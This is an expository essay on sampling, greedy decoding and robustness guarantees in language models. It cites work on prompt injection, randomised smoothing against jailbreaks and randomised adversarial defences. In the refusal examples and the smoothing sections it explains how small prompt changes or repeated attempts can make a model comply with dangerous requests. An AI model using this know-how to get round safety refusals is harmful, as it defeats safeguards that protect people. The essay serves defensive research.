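# Nondeterminism and robustness in language models: sampling, greedy decoding and run-to-run variation

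## Output distributions, decoding rules and the meanings of robustness

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of each unit of text that might come next. Chatbots, coding assistants and translation systems run such a model repeatedly, adding one unit at a time. A separate procedure, called the decoding rule, picks each unit; some rules pick at random and others do not. Two people who type the same question into the same chatbot may therefore get different answers, so an engineer who guarantees something about the answers has to specify which ones the guarantee covers.

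Some people doubt that anyone can make such a promise. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, guidance from a software-security non-profit on attacks that slip instructions into the text a model processes, says it is unclear whether fool-proof prevention exists, given the "stochastic influence at the heart of the way models work". *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) likewise lists the "inherently probabilistic" character of these models among the reasons why verifying them is hard. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), however, calls it imprecise to describe a model as inherently stochastic, since the same model can run under a rule that involves no chance. Examples are greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next unit, and beam search, which carries several partial texts forward and returns the best. Both positions start from something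 true, but whether a model's output is repeatable is a separate question from whether it is safe.

### From scores to a distribution over texts

The units are called tokens: words, pieces of words, punctuation marks, spaces. A model has a fixed vocabulary of them, usually tens or hundreds of thousands. For any context the network computes one real number per vocabulary entry, and these raw scores are the logits. They can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total:

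p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Hydari and Iqbal use the example of a toy customer-support agent whose four possible next tokens are to look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification or deny the request. Their logits of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 become probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. Aboulalaâ (2026) points out in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. The difference between the two highest logits, called the logit gap, is 1.15 here, which makes the first token a little over three times as probable as the second. If the gap is small, a small disturbance could reverse the order of the two tokens.

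Multiplying next-token probabilities gives the probability of a whole text:

P(w₁, …, wₙ | prompt) = P(w₁ | prompt) × P(w₂ | prompt, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | prompt, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

This is an exact identity of probability theory, so a model that computes only one next-token distribution at a time still determines the probability of every text it could produce. The full distribution over texts is too large to write out. With a vocabulary of 50,000, Hydari and Iqbal count about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible continuations of twenty tokens.

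So far nothing random has happened. Once training ends the weights stay fixed, and computing the logits is a long series of multiplications, sums and other ordinary operations. Training does use random tricks, such as dropout, which blanks out some of the network's internal values, but standard software disables dropout when the model is in use. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few specialised sub-networks, look like a counterexample, and Hydari and Iqbal answer that the network computes this choice from its input: it is a "routing decision, not a coin flip". With exact arithmetic, the same prompt yields the same distribution to the last digit. (Real hardware rounds its numbers, and the rounding can differ between runs, but that is a fact about the machinery.)

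In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) criticise deterministic output, but their idealised account still treats a model as a fixed function from an input text to a distribution over output texts. They also write that language models implement distributions, "not fixed functions". The two descriptions can be consistent because the fixed function returns a distribution rather than a single text, much as a forecast can give a 60 per cent chance of rain without being random itself.

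### Decoding rules

*Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses "decoding" for the procedures that turn a model's output distributions into output sequences, and divides the classical ones into deterministic and stochastic. Aboulalaâ instead divides decoding into two stages. The rule may first reshape the next-token distribution, and then it draws a token. Aboulalaâ compares the draw to throwing a dart at a line of length one, cut into pieces whose lengths equal the tokens' probabilities. Reshaping changes the pieces, while the throw itself carries no information about language.

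Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token instead of sampling. It appends that token to the context and runs the model again, until the most probable token is the end-of-text token or the text reaches a length limit. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) treats this as a degenerate distribution, one with all its mass on a single token. This is convenient because any definition that works for random outputs then also covers greedy decoding.

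Beam search looks further ahead than greedy decoding by keeping a fixed number k of partial texts. At each step it extends each of them by every token in the vocabulary, multiplies out the probabilities, and retains the k best candidates. It returns the finished text with the highest score. Many versions correct for length, since every extra token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than one and long texts would otherwise tend to score lower. Beam search involves no random sampling. As Wang and colleagues note, it is not guaranteed to find the most probable text, though it does better than greedy decoding.

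Pure sampling draws each token at random from the model's next-token distribution. The difficulty is the tail of the distribution, which contains many tokens that are each very improbable. Aboulalaâ supposes that implausible tokens together hold 3 per cent of the probability at each step. The chance of avoiding all of them over 500 tokens is then 0.97⁵⁰⁰, or less than one in a million, and a single bad token becomes part of the context for everything after it. Deployed systems therefore usually adjust the distribution before drawing from it.

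The first adjustment, temperature, divides every logit by a positive number T before applying softmax. In the customer-support example, T = 0.5 raises the leading token from 0.637 to 0.869, while T = 2 lowers it to 0.453 and raises "deny the request" from 0.019 to 0.079. As T approaches zero, the distribution concentrates on the top token. Setting T to zero would mean dividing by zero, so software usually decodes greedily at that setting, and "temperature zero" has become another name for greedy decoding. If two tokens tie exactly for the highest logit, however, the limit of the formula splits the probability evenly between them, whereas a greedy program picks one by a fixed convention, typically the one with the lower index.

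Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, sets the probabilities of the rest to zero, rescales, and draws. Top-p sampling (also called nucleus sampling) keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so the set is smaller when the distribution is concentrated and larger when it is flat. With k = 2, the support agent could only look up the order or escalate. With p = 0.9, it could also ask for clarification, because the probabilities of the first two tokens add up to only 0.839. It could not deny the request under either setting. Lowering the temperature cannot rule out a denial, because every token keeps some positive probability at any T above zero, and this difference matters for any claim that a system will never produce a certain text.

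A computer draws random numbers with a pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic algorithm whose output looks random. The seed sets the generator's starting state. Hydari and Iqbal show by induction that two copies of a model with the same context and generator state will produce the same text. Both copies compute the same distribution and receive the same number, so they select the same token. Their contexts then match again, and the argument repeats. The tutorial includes a script in which two separately loaded copies of GPT-2, a small, older model, sample from their top 50 candidates under one seed and should write identical text. Sampling can therefore be perfectly repeatable, provided the arithmetic repeats too. The seed selects one of the possible texts, and a different seed may select another.

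The choice of decoding rule can change which text a model produces. Suppose that after some prompt, token A has probability 0.6 and token B has 0.4, and every text ends one token later. After A, the probability is spread over several endings, and the most likely has only 0.3. After B, one ending has 0.9. Greedy decoding picks A and produces a text with probability 0.18, while a search for the most probable text picks B and finds one with probability 0.36.

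- Greedy decoding takes A and then the best ending after A, and returns a text of probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18.
- Beam search of width two keeps both A and B, compares 0.18 with 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and returns the text that begins with B.
- Sampling returns the first text on 18 per cent of runs, the second on 36 per cent, and some other text on the remaining 46 per cent.

Greedy decoding misses the more probable text because choosing the most probable token at each step does not always maximise the probability of the whole text. If the text beginning with B contained a leaked password, greedy decoding would never return it, beam search would return it every time, and sampling would return it on roughly one run in three. If the password were in the A text instead, greedy decoding would return it every time and beam search never would. Both rules are perfectly repeatable in either case. When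 sampling, a top-p threshold of 0.5 would rule out B, since A's probability alone reaches the threshold, while a temperature of 0.5 would only reduce B's probability from 0.4 to about 0.31.

The longer the text, the less likely sampling is to reproduce the greedy output. If the most likely token has probability 0.45 at each of ten steps, sampling will produce the greedy text about once in 2,900 runs. A tester who examines only the greedy text is therefore examining output that users of a sampling system will almost never see.

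Many people use systems that sample. Aboulalaâ reports that conversational and creative systems had largely given up beam search by 2026, because the most probable text tends to be short, bland or repetitive, and names top-p as the default in the deployed chat systems of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Beam search suits translation and speech recognition, where the input largely determines the output. Greedy decoding has fallen out of use less than beam search, and Wang and colleagues describe it as widely used and commonly available through standard programming interfaces. The reply to the sceptics is therefore correct about what one can do with a model, but only partly correct about how most people use one.

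### Deterministic and probabilistic robustness

The standard definitions of robustness come from work on networks that give exactly one output per input. *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2020) defines a network N as robust for a set X of inputs of interest and a set Y of permissible outputs if N(x) lies in Y for every x in X. When a network does not meet this definition, it may still be useful to know how likely it is to fail. The paper therefore puts a probability distribution μ over X and looks for provable bounds on the probability that N(x) lies in Y when x is drawn from μ.

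They applied this to images of faces. X was a line of internal codes along which a network gradually added a moustache to a photograph, and Y contained the images in which a second network still detected the same attribute, such as baldness or youth. For 30 of 40 attributes, they proved that the detector's output stayed the same along the entire line. For "no beard" the output changed, and they proved that it was correct on a fraction of the line between 0.83522 and 0.83528. *Data-Driven Certification of Neural Networks with Random Input Noise* (2020) draws the same distinction and calls the deterministic notion too strong for many applications, particularly those with random inputs.

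In both works, only the input is random. When a language model uses a sampling rule D, the output D(x) is also random, even for a fixed prompt x. The deterministic definition can be extended to cover every possible output. A deterministic guarantee then means that for every prompt in X, every text that D can return with positive probability is acceptable. Greedy decoding returns only one text per prompt, so in that case the extended definition is the same as the 2020 one. Under pure sampling, every finite text has positive probability, so the guarantee fails if even one text is unacceptable. Truncation can restore the guarantee if it happens to make the unacceptable texts impossible, and so can a reliable filter on the output. The definition does not require repeatable output, so a program that picks at random among three acceptable replies satisfies it.

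A probabilistic guarantee puts a number on the chance of an unacceptable output, and it should specify whether that number describes randomness in the choice of prompt, in the model's own output, or in both. According to *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, earlier estimates of harmful output drew prompts from a dataset, so they captured the first kind of randomness but neglected the second. The distinction matters because a 1 per cent failure rate over a hundred prompts might mean that each prompt fails once in a hundred runs, or that one prompt fails every time and an attacker who found it could reliably cause the failure.

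Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, hold the prompt fixed and add up the probabilities of all complete responses that pass a given check:

P = Σ (probability of response s) × [1 if s passes, 0 if not]

A third definition combines the other two. One form of the guarantee in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) requires that, for every altered prompt within a set distance of the original, the output be safe with at least a stated probability. This seems the most natural form for security work, because an attacker chooses the prompt but normally not the random draw that determines the output, although an attacker who can retry gets a new draw each time.

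The word "deterministic" can also mislead when it describes a verifier. Wadhwa and colleagues call BEAVER a deterministic verifier, meaning that its upper and lower bounds on P are certain. P is still a probability, so the guarantee is probabilistic even though the bounds are certain. A confidence interval from repeated sampling gives a weaker guarantee. Even the 99.99 per cent intervals that Mirman and colleagues compared with their own bounds have a small chance of being wrong.

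### Three senses of "the same output"

Reproducibility concerns what happens when the same request is repeated. *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), an article on copyright and generative AI, illustrates the terms with a function that capitalises text. If "apple banana" always becomes "APPLE BANANA", the function is deterministic. If the capitals vary from run to run, it is non-deterministic, and the eleven letters allow 2,048 possible results. It is also stochastic if probability theory describes how those results come about. The article's most satisfying reason for believing that it does is that somebody built the function that way.

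Sampling meets this condition because the decoding rule defines the distribution it draws from. Residual variation, the differences that remain between runs after sampling is off, may not. No one designed its probabilities, and they may depend on the hardware or on what else a server is doing at the time. This makes a probabilistic guarantee hard to give, since it has to refer to a stable distribution.

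Joshi and colleagues separate three kinds of stability. Bitwise determinism, the strictest, requires identical output on every run and, implicitly, identical intermediate values. Under distributional reproducibility, individual answers can differ as long as their frequencies stay the same. Semantic stability requires only that the meaning or the task outcome stay the same.

Joshi and colleagues present these in descending order of strictness. Identical text is indeed the strictest, because text that is always identical has a constant meaning and a (trivially) constant distribution. But neither distributional reproducibility nor semantic stability implies the other. A system may draw from exactly the same distribution every day and answer "yes" on 60 per cent of runs and "no" on the rest, so its distribution is reproducible but its meaning is not stable. The mix of paraphrases may also drift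 from one week to the next while every paraphrase says the same thing. Joshi and colleagues extend semantic stability to cover small changes to the prompt and the preservation of safety constraints, which makes it partly a notion of robustness. It is clearer to reserve the term for repetitions of the same request.

*Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) reports how often repeated outputs differ in wording and in meaning. Fifty outputs were generated for each test item at temperature zero, then grouped once by exact wording and once by a language model's judgement of whether they agreed. The wording differed about 1 to 7 per cent of the time, depending on the workload, but the meaning was the same more than 99 per cent of the time. In this setting, then, most of the variation that remained at temperature zero was in phrasing. The figure for meaning relies on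 the judging model, however, and data-processing questions may leave less room for disagreement than open conversation does.

None of the three kinds of stability measures whether the output is good. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, lists non-deterministic behaviour as a risk in its AI governance framework. One of its examples is a support assistant that gives one user a definite answer to a billing query and another user a conflicting one. A billing assistant can occupy any of four positions. Here, the relevant inputs are all the ways customers might ask what they owe, and an answer is acceptable if it states the right amount.

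| | Robust | Not robust |
|---|---|---|
| **Reproducible** | Each question gets one fixed answer, and the amount is right however the customer phrases it. | One unusual phrasing gets the same wrong amount every time. |
| **Not reproducible** | The wording changes from run to run, but the amount is always right. | The same question gets the right amount on one run and a wrong one on the next. |

Switching from sampling to greedy decoding moves the assistant up a row, residual variation aside. Its column depends on the text that greedy decoding selects, as with the leaked password. FINOS also describes a code generator that, given identical prompts, writes a clean script on one attempt and introduces subtle errors on another. With greedy decoding, the tool would produce one script per prompt, but not necessarily the clean one, because the decoding rule doesn't select for correctness.

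*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) makes the same distinction for a different threat, an attacker who tampers with training data. It defines two properties that one might certify. Stability means that the attacker cannot change any token of the output. Validity means that the attacker cannot push the output into a set of harmful texts. If an attack changes the first word of a reply from "You" to "To", stability is lost but no harm follows. When an equally small edit changes 2.2 g to 2.3 g, a user may well want stability.

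The OWASP argument goes from a premise about randomness to a conclusion about robustness, but a system with random output can still be robust, as the bottom row of the table shows. The reply from greedy decoding and beam search establishes that deterministic decoding is possible, which puts a system in the top row but doesn't guarantee that it is robust. Hydari and Iqbal do not claim more than that for the reply. They read "temperature zero" narrowly, to mean that the decoder has deliberately stopped sampling, and they warn against assuming that deterministic decoding is always safe.

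## Theoretical arguments about randomness and guarantees

Sceptics claim that a system that samples its output cannot meet a deterministic guarantee. By the earlier definition, a sampler meets such a guarantee for a set of prompts exactly when every unacceptable text has probability zero on each of those prompts. Whether the sceptics are right depends on which decoding rules can satisfy that condition.

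### Where the zeros can come from

The probability of a text is the product of its next-token probabilities, so it is zero only if at least one of them is zero. To guarantee that unacceptable texts never appear, a decoding rule must give zero probability to at least one token in each of them. Plain softmax gives every token a positive probability, because the exponential of any finite number is positive. Rounding on a computer can turn a tiny probability into zero, but nobody chooses which texts this removes. The sceptics are therefore right on the narrow point that sampling from the unmodified distribution cannot provide this guarantee.

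Truncation rules such as top-k and top-p give some tokens zero probability. But they select those tokens using the model's probabilities, which may have little to do with whether a text is acceptable, and a different prompt may raise a bad token above the cutoff. A guarantee also requires knowing which whole texts a rule excludes. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022), which proposes a truncation rule, acknowledges that this is very difficult to work out.

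Grammar-constrained decoding lets an engineer choose which tokens get zero probability. A formal grammar is a set of rules that defines which strings are valid, such as the rules for well-formed JSON, a common data format. At each step, a parser reads the text so far and lists the tokens that could still lead to a valid string. The decoder sets the probabilities of all other tokens to zero, which is called masking, and rescales the rest. If the grammar for the customer-support agent contained no action for denying a request, masking would reduce that token's probability from 0.019 to zero and raise the other three to 0.649, 0.206 and 0.145.

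*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that sampling with such a mask yields only strings in the grammar, provided that generation terminates. Every draw comes from the permitted tokens, so the partial text can always be completed into a valid string. The condition can fail in practice, since a length limit can cut off a JSON object halfway. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) notes that the method also works with greedy decoding, beam search and top-k sampling. The guarantee of validity comes from the mask, so it is the same for sampling and greedy decoding.

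Masking also affects the relative probabilities of valid strings. *GrammarRL* (2026) points out that each masking decision is local. The mask depends on whether a token can lead to a valid string, not on the total probability of the valid strings that follow from it, which would generally be impractical to compute. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives an example in which a model assigns equal probability to 17 valid strings. Each should have a probability of 1/17, but masking distorts this. Suppose that one string begins with 0, the other sixteen begin with 1, and the model gives the two first tokens equal probability. The string beginning with 0 then appears half the time. Invalid strings still have probability zero, so the deterministic guarantee holds, but a failure rate measured without the mask may not hold with it.

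All this depends on a constraint that a program can check token by token, such as JSON syntax. No known parser can check that a text contains no misleading medical advice, and for properties like that developers usually settle for making bad outputs rare. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) gives a reason to doubt that rarity is enough against an attacker. Within its theoretical framework, if a model has any positive probability of exhibiting a behaviour, some prompts can trigger that behaviour, with a probability that increases with the length of the prompt. Training that makes a behaviour less likely without removing it is then unsafe against adversarial prompts. The attacker does not rely on unlucky draws, because the prompt changes the output distribution itself.

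### Sampling as a function of prompt and seed

Whether a sampler counts as random depends partly on whether its seed counts as part of its input. Hydari and Iqbal argue by induction that a prompt x and a seed s together determine one text, F(x, s), as long as the arithmetic gives the same results on every run. A deterministic guarantee for the sampler is then an ordinary guarantee about a deterministic function, and it requires F(x, s) to be acceptable for every prompt in the set and every seed the system might use.

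Once the random numbers are fixed, sampling is greedy decoding on shifted scores. This follows from an identity that *Permute-and-Flip* (Zhao, Li and Wang, 2024) uses for watermarking. For each token, the sampler draws a number r uniformly between 0 and 1 and adds −log(−log r) to the token's logit divided by the temperature. Picking the token with the highest total gives exactly the distribution of softmax sampling. With the support agent's logits of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 at temperature one, and draws of 0.2, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.9, the totals are 2.02, 2.38, 1.37 and 1.25. The agent therefore escalates the case, although looking up the order had the highest logit.

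Watermarking schemes use this to hide a statistical signal in a model's text that a detector can later recognise. One scheme that Zhao and colleagues describe computes the numbers from a secret key and the last few tokens. The same prompt then always leads to the same text, again if the arithmetic repeats, but without the key nobody can feasibly distinguish the scheme's output distribution from that of ordinary sampling.

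Taken literally, the seed argument implies that a sampler cannot produce every text. A 64-bit seed has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values, far fewer than the 9.5 × 10⁹³ twenty-token continuations counted earlier, so for any one prompt the seeds can produce only a tiny fraction of those continuations. This limit is useless as a guarantee because there is no practical way to learn which texts the sampler cannot produce.

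The guarantee a system can offer depends on who controls the random seed. If users can set the seed, an attacker can choose it, so a guarantee has to cover every possible value. If the server draws a fresh seed in secret, a probabilistic guarantee over seeds makes sense, but only for a single request. If the operator fixes one seed for everybody, the system is as repeatable as greedy decoding, and only as safe as the texts that seed selects.

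### Greedy decoding near a tie

Deterministic decoding does not guarantee robustness, as a simple example shows. Suppose a model's first token determines whether it refuses a dangerous request, and the probability of refusing is 0.51. Adding "please" to the request lowers this probability to 0.49. Greedy decoding then goes from always refusing to never refusing, while under sampling the refusal rate falls only from 51 to 49 per cent.

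That steadiness gives little protection here, because sampling already failed on 49 per cent of runs with the original wording. An attacker who sent that wording five times would get at least one harmful answer with probability 1 − 0.51⁵, or about 97 per cent. Averaged over the two wordings, sampling and greedy decoding both fail half the time, but greedy decoding concentrates its failures on one wording. Joshi and colleagues argue that determinism makes an exploit reliably reproducible once someone has discovered it.

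With a wider margin, the comparison favours greedy decoding. If the probability of refusing fell from 0.99 to 0.97, greedy decoding would still refuse both versions every time, while the failure rate under sampling would triple from 1 to 3 per cent. In a two-way choice like this one, guaranteeing the acceptable option on every relevant prompt requires its probability to stay above one half under greedy decoding and to be exactly one under pure sampling. The guarantee is therefore much easier to meet with greedy decoding, but someone still has to show that the margin exists on untested prompts.

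### How far a small change can move the output

Zhao and colleagues give a bound that explains why sampling moved so little. They call a decoding rule L-robust if a small change in the logits can change the probability of any token only by a limited factor. Let u be the original logits and ũ the changed ones, and suppose that no logit moves by more than δ. The rule is L-robust if, for every token y,

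|log( p̃(y) / p(y) )| ≤ L × δ

where p(y) and p̃(y) are the probabilities of choosing y before and after the change. "Stability" is a better word for this than robustness, because the definition ignores whether the tokens are any good. Softmax sampling at temperature T satisfies it with L = 2/T. Zhao and colleagues take this from a known theorem in differential privacy, a field that studies how much an output can reveal about its input data, but a direct proof is short:

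1. The softmax probability of y is exp(u(y)/T) divided by a total over all tokens.
2. If u(y) moves by at most δ, the numerator changes by a factor between exp(−δ/T) and exp(δ/T).
3. Every term in the total changes by a factor within the same range, and therefore so does the total.
4. In the worst case the two changes compound, so the probability changes by a factor of at most exp(2δ/T), whose logarithm is (2/T) × δ.

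In the refusal example, the logit gap between refusing and complying is log(0.51/0.49), or about 0.04. Lowering the refusal logit by 0.04 and raising the compliance logit by 0.04 reduces the probability of refusal from 0.51 to 0.49. At temperature one, the bound limits the change in any probability to about 8 per cent of its value, and the actual change is about 4 per cent. The bound loosens as the temperature falls. With the same starting logits, the same shift would reduce the refusal rate from 60 to 40 per cent at T = 0.1, and from 98 to 2 per cent at T = 0.01.

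Greedy decoding is the limit of this process, and no finite L works for it. At a near-tie, an arbitrarily small δ can take a token's probability from one to zero, and the logarithm of that ratio is infinite. Away from ties, greedy decoding is stable. If the logit gap exceeds 2δ, no change of size δ can reverse the order of the two leading tokens. With the support agent's gap of 1.15, every logit could shift by 0.57 without affecting the greedy choice, although the sampling probabilities could change. The stability guarantee for argmax, which picks the highest-scoring token, therefore depends on the gap. Softmax sampling has a guarantee that holds everywhere, but it doesn't ensure an identical result.

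Zhao and colleagues also list beam search, top-k and top-p as lacking the property. Top-k and top-p lack it because a token just below the cut-off has probability zero, and a tiny change in the logits can let it in. This is in tension with the zero-probability condition, since the cut-off that makes some texts impossible also causes the instability. A grammar mask avoids this problem because it depends on the text so far and not on the logits. The same proof therefore gives softmax sampling over the permitted tokens the constant 2/T.

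A decoder can be as stable as softmax sampling with slightly less randomness. The decoder that Zhao and colleagues propose shuffles the vocabulary and goes through it in order, accepting each token with probability exp((u(y) − u*)/T), where u(y) is the token's logit and u* is the highest logit, and stopping at the first token it accepts. This rule has the same constant, 2/T, as softmax sampling but picks tokens with lower logits less often. With two tokens, a logit gap of 3 and a temperature of one, it chooses the runner-up 2.5 per cent of the time, against 4.7 per cent for softmax sampling.

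The bound is a limited guarantee of robustness. It covers changes to the logits, but users and attackers change prompts, and a one-word edit can change the logits a lot. It also applies to one token at a time. Over n tokens the exponents add up, so with δ = 0.01 at temperature one, the probability of a 500-token text could change by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Finally, the bound limits how much a distribution changes, whether or not that distribution was safe to begin with. A model that complies with a dangerous request 49 per cent of the time will still comply about that often after a small change to the logits.

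### Randomised classifiers

Whether randomness itself can defend against an attacker has been studied for longer in classifiers, networks that assign one of several labels to an input. An attacker tries to get a wrong label by altering the input slightly, for instance by changing pixels too little for a person to notice. The adversarial risk is the error rate when the attacker makes the worst permitted change to every input.

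Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, treat adversarial attacks as a game between a defender who picks a classifier and an attacker who changes its inputs. If the attacker is penalised even slightly for changing inputs, the deterministic game has no equilibrium, because the attacker has a best response to any classifier, and the defender would then rather have picked a different one. They prove that for any deterministic classifier, some random mixture of two classifiers does better against this attacker. In their toy example, an attacker succeeds on 8 points against the original classifier and on 7 after the defender retrains it on attacked examples. A mixture that picks between two classifiers with equal odds lowers the expected number to 6.5. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, their mixture kept 55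 per cent accuracy under a strong attack, against 42 per cent for a single classifier trained on attacked images. They acknowledge that the mixture came with no certificate, so a better attack might have lowered its accuracy.

Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, work out when mixing helps. Imagine a picture of a cat and two classifiers that both label it correctly. The attacker can fool one by brightening the picture and the other by darkening it, but no single change fools both. Either classifier alone fails every time. If the defender picks one at random after the attacker has committed to a change, the attack succeeds half the time. They call this a matching-penny configuration, after the children's game, and prove that

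risk of the mixture = average risk of its members − average matching-penny gap

The gap for a given input is the share of the mixture that the attacker can fool using a separate change for each member, minus the largest share that a single change can fool. For the cat, it is 1 − ½ = ½. A mixture beats the best available classifier only if the average gap is larger than the difference between the members' average risk and the best classifier's risk. When every change that fools one member also fools the others, mixing does not reduce risk.

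With only two labels, however, randomness is never necessary. Let h(x) be the probability that a randomised classifier gives input x the label 1. For any threshold α between 0 and 1, a deterministic classifier can answer 1 whenever h(x) exceeds α. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that the randomised classifier's risk is at least the average risk of these threshold classifiers over all α, so at least one of them does as well as the randomised classifier or better. In the cat example, a deterministic rule could answer "cat" whenever either classifier does. Neither brightening nor darkening the picture would then fool it, although it might mistake more dogs for cats.

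The refusal example has the same structure. Greedy decoding in effect refuses when the probability of refusing exceeds one half, and a designer could choose a different threshold. A rule that refused whenever that probability exceeded 0.3 would refuse both wordings every time, but it would also refuse more harmless requests.

The two papers can both be right, because a better deterministic classifier may exist outside the family that a given training method can produce, in which case a mixture of ordinary classifiers may be the best option available. The two-label theorem also fails with three or more labels. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, construct several data distributions on which switching to a randomised classifier significantly reduces the lowest achievable risk, and identify three structural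 conditions that the data must meet for this to happen. The two-label theorem therefore covers a safety filter that only accepts or rejects, but not a choice among tens of thousands of tokens. All these results concern average error under attack, which randomness can lower without coming close to a deterministic guarantee.

They also assume that the attacker gets one try. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) drops that assumption. If a randomised classifier labels an attacked input correctly with probability p, it does so on all of N independent tries with probability pᴺ, which is about 35 per cent for p = 0.9 and ten tries. A version with a fixed seed gives the same answer every time, so repetition gains the attacker nothing. That answer may be wrong for a particular input, but the fixed seed still has the advantage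 on average over inputs.

Lucas and colleagues conclude that randomness is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for robustness. They attacked three published defences with and without fixed seeds. Fixing the seed barely changed the robustness of two. The third, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and cleans it with a second network. Its accuracy under attack was 88 per cent with fresh noise but only 67 per cent with one fixed noise pattern. It had to alternate among three patterns to match the original. So most of its protection came from the cleaning step, but varying the noise also helped.

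### Randomised smoothing and its bounds for language models

One of the two defences that lost almost nothing was randomised smoothing, which underlies many of the proofs in this area. It makes many noisy copies of an input, runs a base classifier on each, and takes a majority vote. The underlying quantity is an average over the noise,

g(x) = average of f(z) over noisy copies z of x

where f(z) is 1 if the base classifier gives the right answer and 0 otherwise. No chance remains in g itself. The program draws random copies only because computing the exact average would take too long.

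The average is stable because the noisy copies of two similar inputs overlap. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on an image, an attacker who moves the image a distance d can lower g from p to no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the base classifier is right on 99 per cent of noisy copies and the attacker moves the image a distance σ, it is still right on at least 90.8 per cent of the new noisy copies. The proof does not depend on how the base classifier works, so the method suits networks too large to analyse.

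*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* applies the idea to text. It first shows why attacks alone cannot establish how well a randomised defence works. When the attacker had full knowledge of the defence, three open models refused at most 2 per cent of harmful requests under four deterministic defences, but 62 to 88 per cent under randomised ones. The paper treats the higher figures as a loose upper limit on robustness, because noise can make a working attack harder to find without eliminating it. It then proves a lower limit on robustness.

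The simplest version replaces each token of a request with a blank, independently, with probability β, and asks a safety detector whether the result looks harmful. Suppose that the detector flags a share p of the noisy copies, and that an attacker then substitutes d tokens. With probability βᵈ the noise blanks out every substituted position, and what is left is the same as it would have been without the attack. In all other cases the proof assumes the worst. The detector therefore still flags at least

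p − (1 − βᵈ)

of the noisy copies. With β = 0.1 and two substitutions, even a detector that originally flagged every copy is certain to flag only 1 per cent of them afterwards.

The defence can get a guarantee from numbers like these only if it treats a request as harmful on very little evidence. The paper sets its threshold at 0.0046 per cent of noisy copies, after calibrating it on harmless prompts. At that setting, with noise that swaps in random tokens instead of blanks, a detector built on OpenAI's GPT-4o withstands an average of 2.02 arbitrary substitutions across 50 harmful requests. The paper's annotations suggest that little more is possible for such short requests, because a person could change only about 2.12 tokens on average before the harmful meaning might disappear. When the threshold was raised to 10 per cent in a set of representative cases, the average number of substitutions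 withstood fell to zero. The formula for blanks shows why, since surviving even one substitution at that threshold would require p to be exactly one, which no finite number of samples can establish.

These guarantees apply to a defence that relies on random noise, which contradicts the view that randomness makes guarantees impossible. But they are narrow. They cover a detector's classification of a request, not the text that a model writes in reply, and they allow for only two or three changed words, far fewer than an attacker would normally try.

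### The argument from specification

Every guarantee so far has relied on a set of acceptable outputs that someone wrote down: strings in a grammar, correct labels, a "harmful" verdict on a harmful request. Some writers argue that language models usually lack such a set, and that the dispute over determinism is a distraction. The blog post *Nondeterminism's not the problem* makes the case with compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine code. A compiler that chose at random which processor register holds each value would produce a different program file on every run, but every file would do what the source code says. A language model at temperature zero would write the same code from the same prompt every time, but a programmer would still have to check it. The post attributes the difference to the Java language specification, whose 892 pages state what each piece of code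 must do. A prompt has no such specification, so a disappointing output can't be identified as a bug.

Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024), in *Specifications*, make the argument more carefully by separating a statement specification, which describes what a task should accomplish, from a solution specification, which describes how to check a result. "Solve x³ − x = 0" provides both, since anyone can check a proposed answer by substituting it into the equation. Most requests to a chatbot provide neither precisely. They ask how anyone can determine whether a system performs a task correctly if nobody has specified the task. They count structured outputs such as JSON as progress but observe that these typically describe the syntax of an answer more than its meaning. For example, a grammar can ensure that a billing assistant returns a number in the right field, but not that the number is what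 the customer owes.

In the definition of robustness, the specification supplies the set Y. Without a specification, the guarantee that N(x) lies in Y for every x has no content, and neither does a probabilistic guarantee. The argument is hard to fault up to this point.

The best reply is that a guarantee requires showing that the system meets its specification, and determinism makes that much easier. Suppose that an assistant accepts only 200 fixed questions and that a reliable check exists for each answer. If the system always gives the same answer to the same question, running every question once and checking the answers proves a deterministic guarantee. If it samples, one pass on each question proves very little, because a question that fails on 1 per cent of runs will usually pass a single test. Joshi and colleagues oppose determinism as a default but grant that it is extremely valuable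 for debugging, regression testing and some scientific audits. Lucas and colleagues recommend deterministic defences partly because evaluators can examine them more easily.

Some specifications also require consistency across outputs. For example, a bank may require that two customers in the same circumstances get the same answer. A sampler can break this rule even when each answer is acceptable on its own, so the claim that determinism is irrelevant is false for such requirements.

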